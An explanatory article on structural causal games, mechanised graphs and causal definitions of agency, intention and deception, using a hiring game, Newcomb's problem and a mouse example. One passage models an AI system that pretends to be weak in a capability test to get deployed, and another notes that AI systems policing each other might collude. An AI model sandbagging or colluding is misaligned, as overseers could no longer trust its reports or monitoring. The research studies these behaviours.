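# Structural causal games and mechanised causal graphs in Francesco Belardinelli's work on agency and deception

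## Influence diagrams, causal models and structural causal games

A structural causal game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers. It consists of a diagram of their choices, surroundings and payoffs, and equations that link these quantities by cause and effect. Researchers in AI safety use such models because they want to define precisely when a system is an agent, intends an outcome or deceives someone, in terms that observers could check against its behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on language models that left intent out of its definition of lying because nobody had clearly defined intention for such systems.

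Francesco Belardinelli, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has co-written several of these definitions but did not invent the models they use. Hammond and Fox, with Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and DeepMind, introduced structural causal games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt and Matt MacDermott but not Belardinelli, proposed a causal definition of an agent in *Discovering agents* (2022). Belardinelli has contributed applications of this work. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, covered the incentives one agent has to deceive another. The three then defined deception itself in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023) and, with Everitt, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). These four and MacDermott wrote the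 2024 paper on intention.

Many of these people belong to the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Carey of FHI and Everitt of DeepMind founded the group in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and Toronto. On its page, the group describes its interest as using causal models to understand agents and their incentives, with the goal of safe and fair algorithms. A slide in the conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) shows the members, including Francis Rhys Ward and MacDermott from Imperial College London and others from Google DeepMind, Oxford and several other universities. Belardinelli is not on the slide, and his link to the group seems to run through doctoral students: Imperial lists MacDermott as his student and a member of the group, and the *Current members* page of his lab,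 Formal Methods in AI (FMAI), lists both MacDermott and Ward among past doctoral students.

Belardinelli's last paper on causal agency seems to be *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), with MacDermott, James Fox and Everitt. The more recent papers are mostly about other topics. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, a doctoral centre that Belardinelli helps to direct, lists its students' papers in *Publications*. Belardinelli's 2025 entry there is about "shielding", which stops a learning agent from taking unsafe actions, and the two from 2026 are about reward monitoring and more precise estimates in reinforcement learning. News from FMAI in 2026 has the same emphasis, although the lab's front page still includes causal reasoning among its methods.

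### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

All of this work rests on Judea Pearl's classification of questions about a system into levels that need progressively stronger assumptions. Suppose Anna took a tablet for a headache. How likely is it that her headache is gone an hour later? This is a prediction, and records of past headaches are enough to answer it. How likely would recovery be if a doctor gave everyone the tablet, however bad the headache? This question is about an intervention, and the records alone cannot answer it. People with the worst headaches are the most likely to take tablets, which may make the tablets look less effective than they are. Now suppose that Anna took nothing and her head still aches. Would the pain have gone if she had taken the tablet? This is a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome we know.

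For predictions a Bayesian network suffices. It is a graph of variables joined by arrows, without cycles, in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

Pr(v) = ∏ Pr(v | pa_V), with one factor for each variable V.

Interventions require the arrows to represent causes. The intervention do(Y = y) sets the variable Y to the value y from outside the model. It deletes the arrows into Y and leaves every other variable's table unchanged. A soft intervention replaces Y's table with a different one instead of fixing Y at a single value.

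Probabilities alone are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a tablet and half recover without it. The tablet may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the other half from recovering. Comparing average recovery rates cannot distinguish these possibilities. Let E be a hidden coin toss, 0 or 1, that represents everything about the patient outside the model. If the tablet is inert, a patient recovers exactly when E = 1. If it cures some patients and harms others, a patient who takes it recovers when E = 1, and a patient who does not take it recovers when E = 0. Anna did not take the tablet and stayed ill. If the tablet is inert, her E must be 0, and taking it would not have helped. If it cures some patients and harms others, her E must be 1, and taking it would have cured her.

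The equation behind the probabilities determines which of the two answers is correct, and a structural causal model contains such equations. Each variable in the model has an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and its own random input. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, just applied to Anna, is to infer the random inputs from what happened, make the change, and recompute everything downstream with the same inputs. Hammond and colleagues also assume that the random inputs are independent of one another. This restricts modellers, who must then add any hidden cause shared by two variables to the graph as a variable.

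### Diagrams with one decision-maker

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision and utility variables added to its chance variables. Chance variables are drawn as circles, decisions as squares and utilities as diamonds. A decision has no probability table until somebody chooses how to act. A utility measures how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker sees that variable's value before choosing. Analysts developed these diagrams to help people make better decisions, and for that purpose the arrows between chance variables need not be causal.

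In a causal influence diagram, the arrows must represent causal relationships. Hammond and colleagues trace the idea to Heckerman and Shachter, who proposed joining causal models to decision analysis in the 1990s. Adding equations and random inputs for every variable except the decision turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model, which Philip Dawid first put forward in 2002. The missing equation is the policy, which maps the agent's observations and a private random input to its decision. Once the policy is specified, the result is an ordinary structural causal model, and one can ask any of Pearl's questions about it.

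Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, instead used the diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system would do after training. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and therefore their grades, while gender affects none of these. An optimal predictor does not need gender but does use the high school, so its predictions respond to race even though race is not an input. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. In this graph, it disappears if the university withholds the high school from the predictor.

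Their other example is a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The example illustrates the instrumental control incentive, the concept that matters most for the later work on intention. An agent has this incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to its utility. Everitt and colleagues make "a means" precise with a nested counterfactual, in which the posts stay the same but the user has the opinions that a different selection of posts would have produced. If this change alters the expected number of clicks for an optimal system, the system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

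The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. In the recommender's graph, posts → opinions → clicks is such a path. Without one, no choice of equations for the graph can produce the incentive. A path guarantees only that at least one choice of equations produces it, and in a particular system clicks might hardly depend on opinions. Designers can still use the test to find ways to remove an incentive. If they reward the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, the path is gone and changing the user's mind earns the system nothing. Ward and colleagues later proved that their definition of intention has the same graphical test.

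### Several agents: the job-market game

Deception involves more than one agent, and Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had already extended influence diagrams to several agents, mainly to represent and solve games efficiently. In their multi-agent influence diagram, every decision and every utility belongs to one of the agents. An agent's decision rule gives the probability of each action at one decision, given what the agent observes there, and the agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network and each agent has an expected utility. One can then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

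Hammond and colleagues explain their models with a small hiring game. A worker, who knows whether they are hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm decides whether to offer the worker a job, using an automated hiring system that has information about the worker's education but not their temperament. The worker gains 5 from a job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

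| Temperament | University | Firm's decision | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | Hire | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | Yes | Reject | −1 | −1 |
| Hard-working | No | Hire | 5 | 3 |
| Hard-working | No | Reject | 0 | −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | Hire | 3 | −2 |
| Lazy | Yes | Reject | −2 | 0 |
| Lazy | No | Hire | 5 | −2 |
| Lazy | No | Reject | 0 | 0 |

University teaches the worker nothing of value to the firm, so education matters only as a signal. If the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability q, hiring yields 3q − 2(1 − q) on average and rejecting yields −q. Hiring is better whenever q is above 1/3.

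The graph has five variables: the worker's temperament T, the worker's decision D¹, the firm's decision D², and their utilities U¹ and U². Arrows run from T to D¹, because workers know their own temperament, and from D¹ to D², because the firm sees the worker's education. Arrows also run to U¹ from T, D¹ and D², and to U² from T and D² only. There is no arrow from T to D² because the firm does not observe the worker's temperament.

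A game tree, the more familiar picture, has the same content. It starts with a chance move for temperament, branches into two nodes for the worker and four for the firm, and ends in eight leaves, each with a pair of payoffs. Because the firm cannot see temperament, the tree also needs information sets, which are markings that group the nodes the firm cannot tell apart. Each further yes-or-no variable would double the number of leaves in the tree but add only one node to the diagram. The diagram also makes independence easy to see. For anyone who already knows the worker's education, the hiring decision gives no further information about temperament, whatever the policies are. Trees are still more natural for games in which the available moves depend heavily on what happened earlier.

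### Causal games and structural causal games

In Koller and Milch's diagrams a decision already works much like an intervention, but the arrows between other variables need not be causal. Suppose we add the worker's school marks to the hiring game. An arrow from marks to temperament can fit the statistics as well as an arrow from temperament to marks, and both versions then give the same predictions. They differ on what would happen if a teacher raised everybody's marks, because the class would become more hard-working only in the marks-to-temperament version. A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal Bayesian network, one with causal arrows, under every possible set of policies, so it can be used to answer questions about interventions.

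A structural causal game adds the equations that counterfactuals need. In symbols, it is a pair M = (G, θ). The graph G has a set of agents N = {1, …, n}, chance variables X, decisions D = D¹ ∪ … ∪ Dⁿ and utilities U = U¹ ∪ … ∪ Uⁿ, where Dⁱ and Uⁱ belong to agent i. Each of these variables V also has its own random input E_V. The parameters θ give the distribution of the random inputs and, for every chance and utility variable, an equation

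V = f_V(pa_V, E_V),

where pa_V now stands for the values of V's parents other than E_V. Decisions have no equation. The defining condition is that M becomes a structural causal model whenever every agent fills in its policy with deterministic rules of the form D = π_D(pa_D, E_D). In the hiring game the worker's equation is U¹ = 5H − cS, where H is 1 if the firm hires and 0 if not, S is 1 if the worker studies and 0 if not, and c is 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one.

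Hammond and colleagues place their two new models in the bottom right of a grid:

| | No agent | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
| Intervention | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| Counterfactual | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

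A model lower in the grid can also be used to answer the questions that those above it can, but it requires stronger assumptions. One awkward assumption concerns agents who act at random. If a worker tosses a coin to decide whether to go to university, many different equations give the same odds, but as with the tablet, they can imply different counterfactuals. The agent's observed behaviour doesn't determine which equations to use, so Hammond and colleagues adopt the convention that an agent's random draws are independent from one situation to another and from one decision rule to another.

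They also assume that all agents know the game they are in. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) relaxes this assumption with causal Bayesian games, whose players may hold private beliefs about which of several causal graphs is true. But these games don't allow a direct path between the decisions of different players, which excludes the hiring game, where the firm reacts to what the worker did.

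In the following example, the expected payoff is different at each of Pearl's levels. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, the worker goes to university only if hard-working, and the firm hires only graduates. If we see a worker at university, we predict a payoff of 4, because under these policies the worker must be hard-working and will get the job. If an outsider instead sends a randomly chosen worker to university, and the firm does not change its policy, the expected payoff is 3.5, which is the average of 4 for a hard worker and 3 for a lazy one. A worker who did not go to university must be lazy, and would have received 3 by going.

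A lazy worker who stayed away from university earned nothing, so one who understood the firm's policy would go too, and these policies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium. If only a quarter of workers were hard-working, the firm would stop hiring graduates once it learned that the authority was sending everyone to university, because 1/4 is below its threshold of 1/3. A structural causal game with fixed policies cannot represent such a change in policy, so Hammond and colleagues add mechanism variables, which stand for the agents' decision rules and for the probabilities those rules depend on.

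## How mechanised graphs show agents responding to change

Analysts usually draw a game and then work out how the agents will play it. The diagram of the job-market game therefore doesn't show that the firm would hire differently if hard workers became rarer, or that workers would stop studying if the firm ignored degrees. Hammond and colleagues use mechanism variables to put the agents' policies into the graph, so that one can trace how a change in the game affects their behaviour.

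### Mechanism variables and rationality relations

A mechanised graph gives every variable one new parent, a mechanism variable that represents how that variable gets its value. A decision D has the mechanism Π_D, whose possible values are decision rules, such as "go to university only if hard-working". Any other variable V has the mechanism Θ_V, whose value is V's probability table. In the hiring game, temperament's mechanism contains the proportion of hard workers, and the two utilities' mechanisms contain the payoffs.

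Arrows also run between mechanisms, but only into decision rules. The firm may choose its hiring rule based on the proportion of hard workers, its own payoffs and the worker's rule, but the proportion of hard workers does not adapt to anything in the game. Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Agents who adapt break this assumption, and the arrows show which mechanisms each decision rule may respond to.

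The modeller must also say how agents choose. A rationality relation does this for each decision, by stating which decision rules the agent may pick for every setting of the other mechanisms. If agent i plays best responses, the relation allows exactly the rules

π_D ∈ argmax E[Uⁱ],

where the expectation takes all the other mechanisms as given. Several rules may be equally good, which is why this is a relation and not a function. Other relations are possible. One might allow any rule that comes within some small amount ε of the best, to represent an agent who settles for good enough.

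Many of the possible arrows are unnecessary. A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of rules the agent may pick, and modellers can delete the arrows from irrelevant mechanisms. The firm's payoffs, for example, are irrelevant to the worker's rule, because a worker who already knows how the firm hires gains nothing from knowing why it hires that way. For best responses, Hammond and colleagues give a test, with proof, that uses only the graph. The arrow stays if the mechanism can affect what the agent observes before deciding, or if it still carries information about the agent's later payoffs once we know the agent's observations and decision.

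The result depends on the rationality relation. The proportion of hard workers is relevant to the workers' rule even though workers know their own temperament. If there are no lazy workers, any instruction for them counts as a best response, because it makes no difference to the outcome. A stricter relation, which requires sensible choices even in situations that never arise, removes this arrow.

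In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) list the arrows that remain in this game under best responses. The worker and the firm each have a decision rule that depends on the proportion of hard workers, their own payoffs and the other's decision rule. The two rules therefore point at each other, although the original diagram has no cycles. This cycle expresses two conditions that the rules must satisfy together, as in a pair of simultaneous equations, and does not mean that events cause each other in a circle.

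Such conditions can have several solutions or none. If each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the solutions are the Nash equilibria, and a query about the game has one answer for each equilibrium. We can then check whether something is true in every equilibrium, or how high or low a value can be across them.

### The equilibria of the job-market game

Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working, which is above the firm's hiring threshold of 1/3. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium:

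| Who goes to university | Chance that the firm hires a graduate | Chance that it hires a non-graduate | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Any q from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Hard workers, with probability 1/2 | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody | 1 | Anything up to 3/5 | 7/2 |

If nobody studies, education carries no information and the firm hires everyone it meets. It never meets a graduate, so its plan for graduates doesn't affect its payoff and q can be any probability. If hard workers study half the time, exactly a third of non-graduates are hard-working, which leaves the firm indifferent about hiring them. Hard workers get 4 whether or not they study, while lazy workers get 4 if they don't study and 3 if they do. If everybody studies, a lazy worker gets 3, and would rather not study if non-graduates had more than a 3/5 chance of a job.

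Observations can rule out equilibria. If we see a worker at university, we cannot be in the equilibrium where nobody goes, so the worker's expected utility is either 4 or 7/2. If we learn instead that the worker's rule is to go regardless of temperament, their expected utility must be 7/2.

### Changes that agents know about and changes that they do not

Now suppose that an outsider forces the worker to go to university after both agents have fixed their policies. This is a post-policy intervention. It acts on the worker's decision itself, and the firm keeps its hiring rule. In the equilibrium where nobody had planned to study, the worker gets a job with probability q and pays an average study cost of 3/2, so the expected utility is

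5q − 3/2.

Hammond and colleagues report only the end points, −3/2 and 7/2, but every value between them is also an answer, because q can be anything from 0 to 1. In the other two equilibria the firm hires every graduate, so both give 7/2. The worst cases come from a plan for graduates that the firm never expected to use.

A pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable, and agents learn of it before they choose their policies. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a lottery replaces the worker's decision rule and sends each worker to university with probability 1/2. The arrow from that rule to the firm's rule shows that the firm can respond. A degree now shows only that the worker won the lottery, so every applicant has a 1/2 chance of being hard-working. The firm hires them all, and the worker's expected utility is 5 − (1/2)(3/2) = 17/4.

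To separate the effect of the lottery from the effect of the firm's knowledge, we can work out the two missing cases:

| | Firm does not know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody has to go to university | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| A lottery sends half of them | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

Here the worker does at least as well when the firm knows, but that depends on the numbers. In the earlier case, where only a quarter of workers are hard-working and the firm stops hiring, the worker's expected utility would be −7/4, the average cost of studying. To predict the effect of a policy, one therefore has to specify both what it changes and who will know of it when they choose how to act. "Before" and "after" refer to this knowledge, not to the order of moves in the game.

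Hammond and colleagues also model a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Insurers would know of the ban when they set their prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. In a model with two firms and market data from 2013 to 2018, both firms charge new customers £206, the cost of a policy, and renewing customers £244. After the ban, one firm charges everybody £288 and the other £250, because exploiting the 28% of customers who never switch is profitable. The average customer's benefit falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removed the cost of switching, both firms would charge £224 and the benefit would rise to £72. The model has only two firms and one round of pricing, so it is too simple for a forecast, but it shows how a rule meant to help customers could hurt them once firms respond.

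Often only some agents know of a change. Mishra and colleagues extend the method to these cases. They work out and fix the policies of agents who see only the earliest changes, then apply the next change, and so on. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both stay silent and two if both betray. If only one betrays, that person goes free and the other gets five years. An outsider cancels the sentence for joint silence but tells only Alice. Bob still betrays. Alice now thinks that joint silence is also an equilibrium, and if this leads her to stay silent half the time, the expected total prison time rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the new rule is more lenient.

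### Counterfactuals about agents who randomise

Counterfactuals also depend on how agents randomise, since an equilibrium determines only the probabilities with which they act. For example, suppose a firm hires half of all graduates and half of all non-graduates, and has just rejected someone without a degree. If the firm tosses one coin per applicant and ignores education, that person would still have been rejected with a degree. If heads means "hire" for graduates and "reject" for everyone else, they would have been hired. If the firm tosses separate coins for the two groups, the chance that they would have been hired is 1/2. Hammond and colleagues' convention of independent draws is equivalent to using separate coins.

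A counterfactual also depends on which equilibrium the agents would play in the imagined world. After a post-policy change, the agents keep their actual policies. After a pre-policy change, Hammond and colleagues recompute all the policies, which can discard what the observation revealed about them. They describe an alternative that keeps every decision rule the change could not have affected, but it requires tracing the change through the graph's cycles.

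Even simple counterfactuals can have several answers. One example is the expected payoff that a worker who did not go to university would have received by going, with the firm's policy unchanged. If hard workers go half the time, two-thirds of those who do not go are lazy, and the answer is 5 − 5/3 = 10/3. If nobody goes, the answer is 5q − 3/2, where q is the probability that the firm would hire a graduate. Hammond and colleagues give 7/2, which seems to be a slip, since it is correct only if nobody goes and the firm would have hired every graduate.

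### What the modeller must supply

These results all depend on the graph and the rationality relation, which the modeller has to supply. A wrong relation can produce the wrong arrows as well as the wrong equilibria. There may also be no equilibrium, in which case a query returns an empty set. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that this can happen when agents forget what they knew or did earlier and randomise separately at each decision. Their remedies include mixed policies, in which an agent randomises once, over complete plans.

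The common prior assumption, that all agents know which game they are in, is more restrictive. In the causal Bayesian games of *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, players can disagree about the graph, although in its example of an attacker and a defender the disagreement only changes the payoffs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, also allow agents to be wrong about each other's beliefs.

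In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The human can see the true capabilities and wants to deploy the system only if the report is honest. The system wants to be deployed, but wrongly believes that the human is looking for dangerous capabilities and cannot see the ones it has. A highly capable system would then pretend to be weak, and the human would reject it for dishonesty. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system thinks it is playing.

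Foxabbott and colleagues argue that a Nash equilibrium defined over the whole structure of beliefs is a poor guide to behaviour, because it places no restriction on what the human does in the game that exists only in the system's beliefs. The human might act at random there, even though the system would have no reason to expect that. Their alternative starts from the deepest level of belief and works upwards. Suppose the system thinks that the human expects honesty. In the imagined game, the human's best response is to deploy the system if it reports low capabilities, so the system always reports low. The real human foresees this and deploys it only when the report is true. This procedure needs a finite chain of beliefs about beliefs, which the modeller must also supply. The whole model is no longer a single graph, so intervening on mechanisms does not carry over directly.

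### Newcomb's problem on a mechanised graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses mechanised graphs to compare theories of rational choice. It starts from Newcomb's problem, in which you can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

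Their graph has arrows from your decision D and the prediction P to your utility U. Your decision rule Π_D points to D, and the prediction's mechanism Θ_P points to P. Another arrow runs from Π_D to Θ_P, because the prediction depends on how you are disposed to choose. In the job-market game, by contrast, arrows between mechanisms run only into decision rules. Decisions here also have probabilities before the agent chooses, so the graph is not an influence diagram.

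Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, meaning the one that maximises E[U | D = d]. Your action is evidence about your decision rule, and therefore about the prediction and the money. Taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000, so you take one. Causal decision theory maximises E[U | do(D = d)]. The intervention cuts the arrow from Π_D to D, so your action no longer carries any information about the prediction. Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box, so you take both. Functional decision theory maximises E[U | do(Π_D = π)]. Changing the rule changes both your action and the prediction, so you take one box.

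In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second if it expects you to take only that box if you see it full. An evidential reasoner who sees the million has nothing more to learn from the choice and takes both boxes, as a causal reasoner does. Both kinds of reasoner win $11,000 on average, because they nearly always find the second box empty. Agents who follow functional theory choose a rule without first taking the observation into account, a property called updatelessness. They take only the second box when they see the million, and average about $990,000.

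The prediction must depend on the decision rule here. If it depended on the action, someone who took one box only when the million was missing would make every prediction wrong, and the graph would contain a cycle from prediction to action and back.

The third test case is a prisoner's dilemma against a program with the same source code as yours. If intervening on your policy means changing how your own copy runs, the twin is unaffected. If it means changing what the shared code does wherever it runs, the twin changes too. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, already described their theory as intervening on a logical fact about the decision function, where causal theory intervenes on a physical act. MacDermott and colleagues separate this logical notion of causation from updatelessness, which gives six theories:

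| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Condition on D and observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Intervene on D, condition on observations | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | As causal, with logical causation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Condition on Π_D | One box | One box | Cooperate |
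| Updateless causal | Intervene on Π_D | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Intervene on Π_D, with logical causation | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The classification also shows a weakness of functional theory. An evidential reasoner can learn the probabilities it needs by watching similar agents, and a causal reasoner can learn them by running a randomised trial. A functional reasoner needs to know the effects of changing a logical fact, and nobody can yet say, even in principle, what experiment would reveal them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute, since it seems to differ from functional theory only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

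They think these cases matter more for AI systems than for people, because others can copy or inspect a program. Some safety proposals have several AI systems police one another and rely on an equilibrium in which the systems do not collude. Systems that cooperate with their twins might depart from that equilibrium.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that their decision-rule variable does not formally distinguish an agent's expectations from objective expectations. Sjölander instead judges decision theories by how much people would earn if a policy-maker could impose one on everybody. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-box prediction when people follow causal theory instead of evidential theory. Causal theory gains the $1,000 and loses $1 million × Δ, so it does better only if Δ is below 1/1,000. For a predictor that responds to the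 decision rule and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98. For a predictor that uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero, so causal theory does better. On this test, the case for taking one box depends on the arrow from the decision rule to the prediction.

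## Detecting an agent by whether it adapts

In the job-market game, the modeller decided in advance that the worker and the firm were agents. In a machine-learning system, it is often unclear which parts make decisions and what they are trying to achieve. Kenton and colleagues therefore use experiments to identify the agents. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

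A firm is an agent in this sense because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is not an agent, even if it blocks the water perfectly, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means treating something as having beliefs and goals whenever this helps to predict what it does. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned this into a test of compression, in which a system is an agent if naming its objective shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that an agent could make a single yes-or-no choice, which is already too short to compress. The compression test also covers only what a system actually does, so the rock might pass, whereas asking what would happen with a wider pipe distinguishes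 the rock from a plumber.

### A mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves as chosen with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding it. Going right succeeds if the cheese is on the right and the mouse doesn't slip, or if the cheese is on the left and it does:

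0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Changing either the cheese or the ice can reverse the best choice, and changing both restores it:

| Chance that the mouse moves as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An informed mouse switches sides when the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, so it counts as an agent. A smaller change might not reveal this, because going right would still be better if the probability fell only to 0.6. The mouse also needs a way to learn about the change. If experimenters move the cheese in every round, it can learn from earlier rounds, but it cannot adapt to a change made in only one round.

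In the mechanised graph, the mouse's decision rule has arrows from two mechanisms, one for the ice and one for the cheese. The mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues mark this difference by calling an arrow between mechanisms "terminal" if it passes two tests.

To test whether an agent values a variable for its own sake, the experimenter stops the variable from affecting anything else, lets the agent know, and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in the variable's mechanism. The mouse's utility passes this test because it affects nothing else anyway. Its position fails because the mouse can ignore the ice once its position has no effect on finding cheese.

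The other test is whether the decision adapts for the sake of its consequences. The experimenter stops the decision from affecting anything. If the mouse moves at random whatever it chooses, it has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves, so its response disappears and the arrow passes the test. If the response remained, something other than the consequences would have to explain it.

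### From experiments to a game graph

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into algorithms. The first takes the results of interventions on all the variables and mechanisms. It checks whether one variable directly affects another by comparing experiments that change the former and hold everything else fixed, then labels the terminal arrows. The second algorithm classifies a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and as a utility if one leaves it. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent. A third algorithm converts a game graph back into a mechanised graph.

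Even the mouse example has six variables, including mechanisms, so there are 30 possible arrows. Checking each arrow may require an experiment for every combination of values of the other four variables.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- Causal paths from decisions to utilities connect everything that belongs to one agent, and connect nothing that belongs to different agents.
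- Agents play best responses in every situation, including after any change to the mechanisms.
- Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they never switch between equally good rules without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows into them.
- Experimenters can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

The last condition requires a degree of control that is hard to imagine outside a simulation. The fourth rules out anything that adapts for the sake of its consequences but is not a decision. The theorem therefore shows that experiments can recover a game whose agents behave as the definition requires, but not that the definition is right. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds decisions, but it may also report some that do not exist.

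When readers online questioned whether the method was practical, a member of Kenton's team replied that automatic discovery was never the main purpose. In this view, even an experiment that is possible only in principle is useful for settling disputes about how to draw a diagram.

### Two diagrams that missed an incentive

One such dispute concerned actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses these predictions to choose one. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate.

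In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out an apparently reasonable diagram in which only the critic is an agent. Neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the system seems to have no instrumental control incentive over them. But in practice, the system as a whole tries to influence both.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find two agents, because the actor also adapts its choices to how they are scored. This corrects the diagram but leaves the question about incentives open, since the instrumental control incentive applies only to a single agent. A coarser diagram that omits the critic's internal scores has one agent and shows an incentive over the state and the reward. The mistake was to treat the actor as part of the environment. A one-agent diagram can still be correct if its agent is the whole system.

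The other case concerns Everitt, Carey and colleagues' remedy for recommender systems. The remedy rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, which removes its incentive to change users' opinions. But suppose engineers trained the click predictor on past users, whose opinions had changed as they read. If people became easier to influence, the training data would change, and so would the predictor and the recommender's choice of posts. The recommender would be adapting to how its posts influence people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign of goal-directed influence.

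The ordinary diagram is the same however engineers built the predictor. In the mechanised graph, the dependence appears as an arrow from the mechanism for the user's later opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule depends on other mechanisms. They think Everitt, Carey and colleagues probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, but the diagram doesn't show this.

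### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep working as before, so it is not an agent under the definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most policies learned by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy no longer changes once training ends.

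Current language models complicate this verdict. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, but they can change their behaviour in response to instructions or the results of earlier attempts in the same conversation. If we define the policy as the whole mapping from text to actions, that mapping stays the same, so the model is still frozen.

Kenton and colleagues' own treatment of a bandit algorithm suggests a different answer. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Its code never changes, but its choice rule in the second round depends on what happened in the first. When Kenton and colleagues treat the rounds as repetitions of one game, the choice rule responds to the payoffs and the program is an agent. A language model that learns from earlier rounds in a conversation fits the same description. It therefore seems to be an agent if we model individual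 rounds, even if it is a fixed policy when we model whole conversations.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, also count a system as adapting if it receives a description of the change and acts well without retraining. In the online discussion, Kenton and colleagues' team suggested calling systems "proper agents" if they are agents in themselves, as humans are, since we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. It is then useful to ask which changes a language model can adapt to from context alone.

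### How the choice of variables affects the answer

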